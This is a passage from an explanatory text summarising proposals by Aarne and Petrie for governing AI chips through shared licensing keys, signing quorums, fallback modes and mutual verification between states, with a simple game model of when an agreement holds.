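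Another option is to require every state's signature for new rules but only a majority's to extend the current ones. A single state then couldn't shut everything down by refusing to negotiate. If a small group could approve an extension, though, it might agree to a stricter rule in public and secretly extend the old one for its own data centers. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions, but they leave the device's details to future research. With only three states, a majority rule would also let any two act together against the third.

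A third remedy is to let a chip without a current license do some work. The slower fallback mode that Petrie and Aarne discussed is one version. Another would allow small groups of chips to run anything, and larger groups to run only workloads that the authorities had permanently approved, such as answering questions with a model already judged safe. A veto would then stop large training runs without cutting off a hospital's AI service. But a model judged safe today may turn out to be dangerous, and nobody could withdraw the approval.

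Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome the veto, because frontier AI development could then continue only while every major power agreed. They think the veto would be more workable if it applied to chips for AI research but not to those running everyday services. Each power could still threaten the others' research over unrelated trade or territorial disputes.

States could also do without a shared licensing key and use the guarantee processors only to verify one another's claims. A state that broke the agreement would face retaliation, but nobody could switch off its chips. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable than shared rules built into the chips, if verification is enough to deal with the dangers. If one state cheated, the others could drop their own limits immediately, whereas with built-in rules they would first have to find a way around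 them.

They support this with a simple model of two rival powers. Both stay in the agreement if winning an AI race would be worth about 1.5 times as much to them as the current balance of power, the first to cheat would win at most 75% of the time, and the race would carry at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. With these figures, if losing and catastrophe both count as zero, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, times as much as staying in. The agreement therefore holds only if the powers consider a catastrophe worse than losing the race.

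If states share a licensing key, keeping an offline root key above short-lived issuing keys would let them set different quorums for different decisions. New rules and changes to the list of key holders could require every major power's signature, since a refusal would leave the existing system running. Daily license signing could follow a 3-of-5 rule, with no bloc holding three seats. The states could also certify issuing keys a year in advance, as ICANN did to cover nine months during the pandemic, so that if one state refused to sign, they would have a year to negotiate before any chips stopped. The holders would have to keep the unused shares offline until needed.
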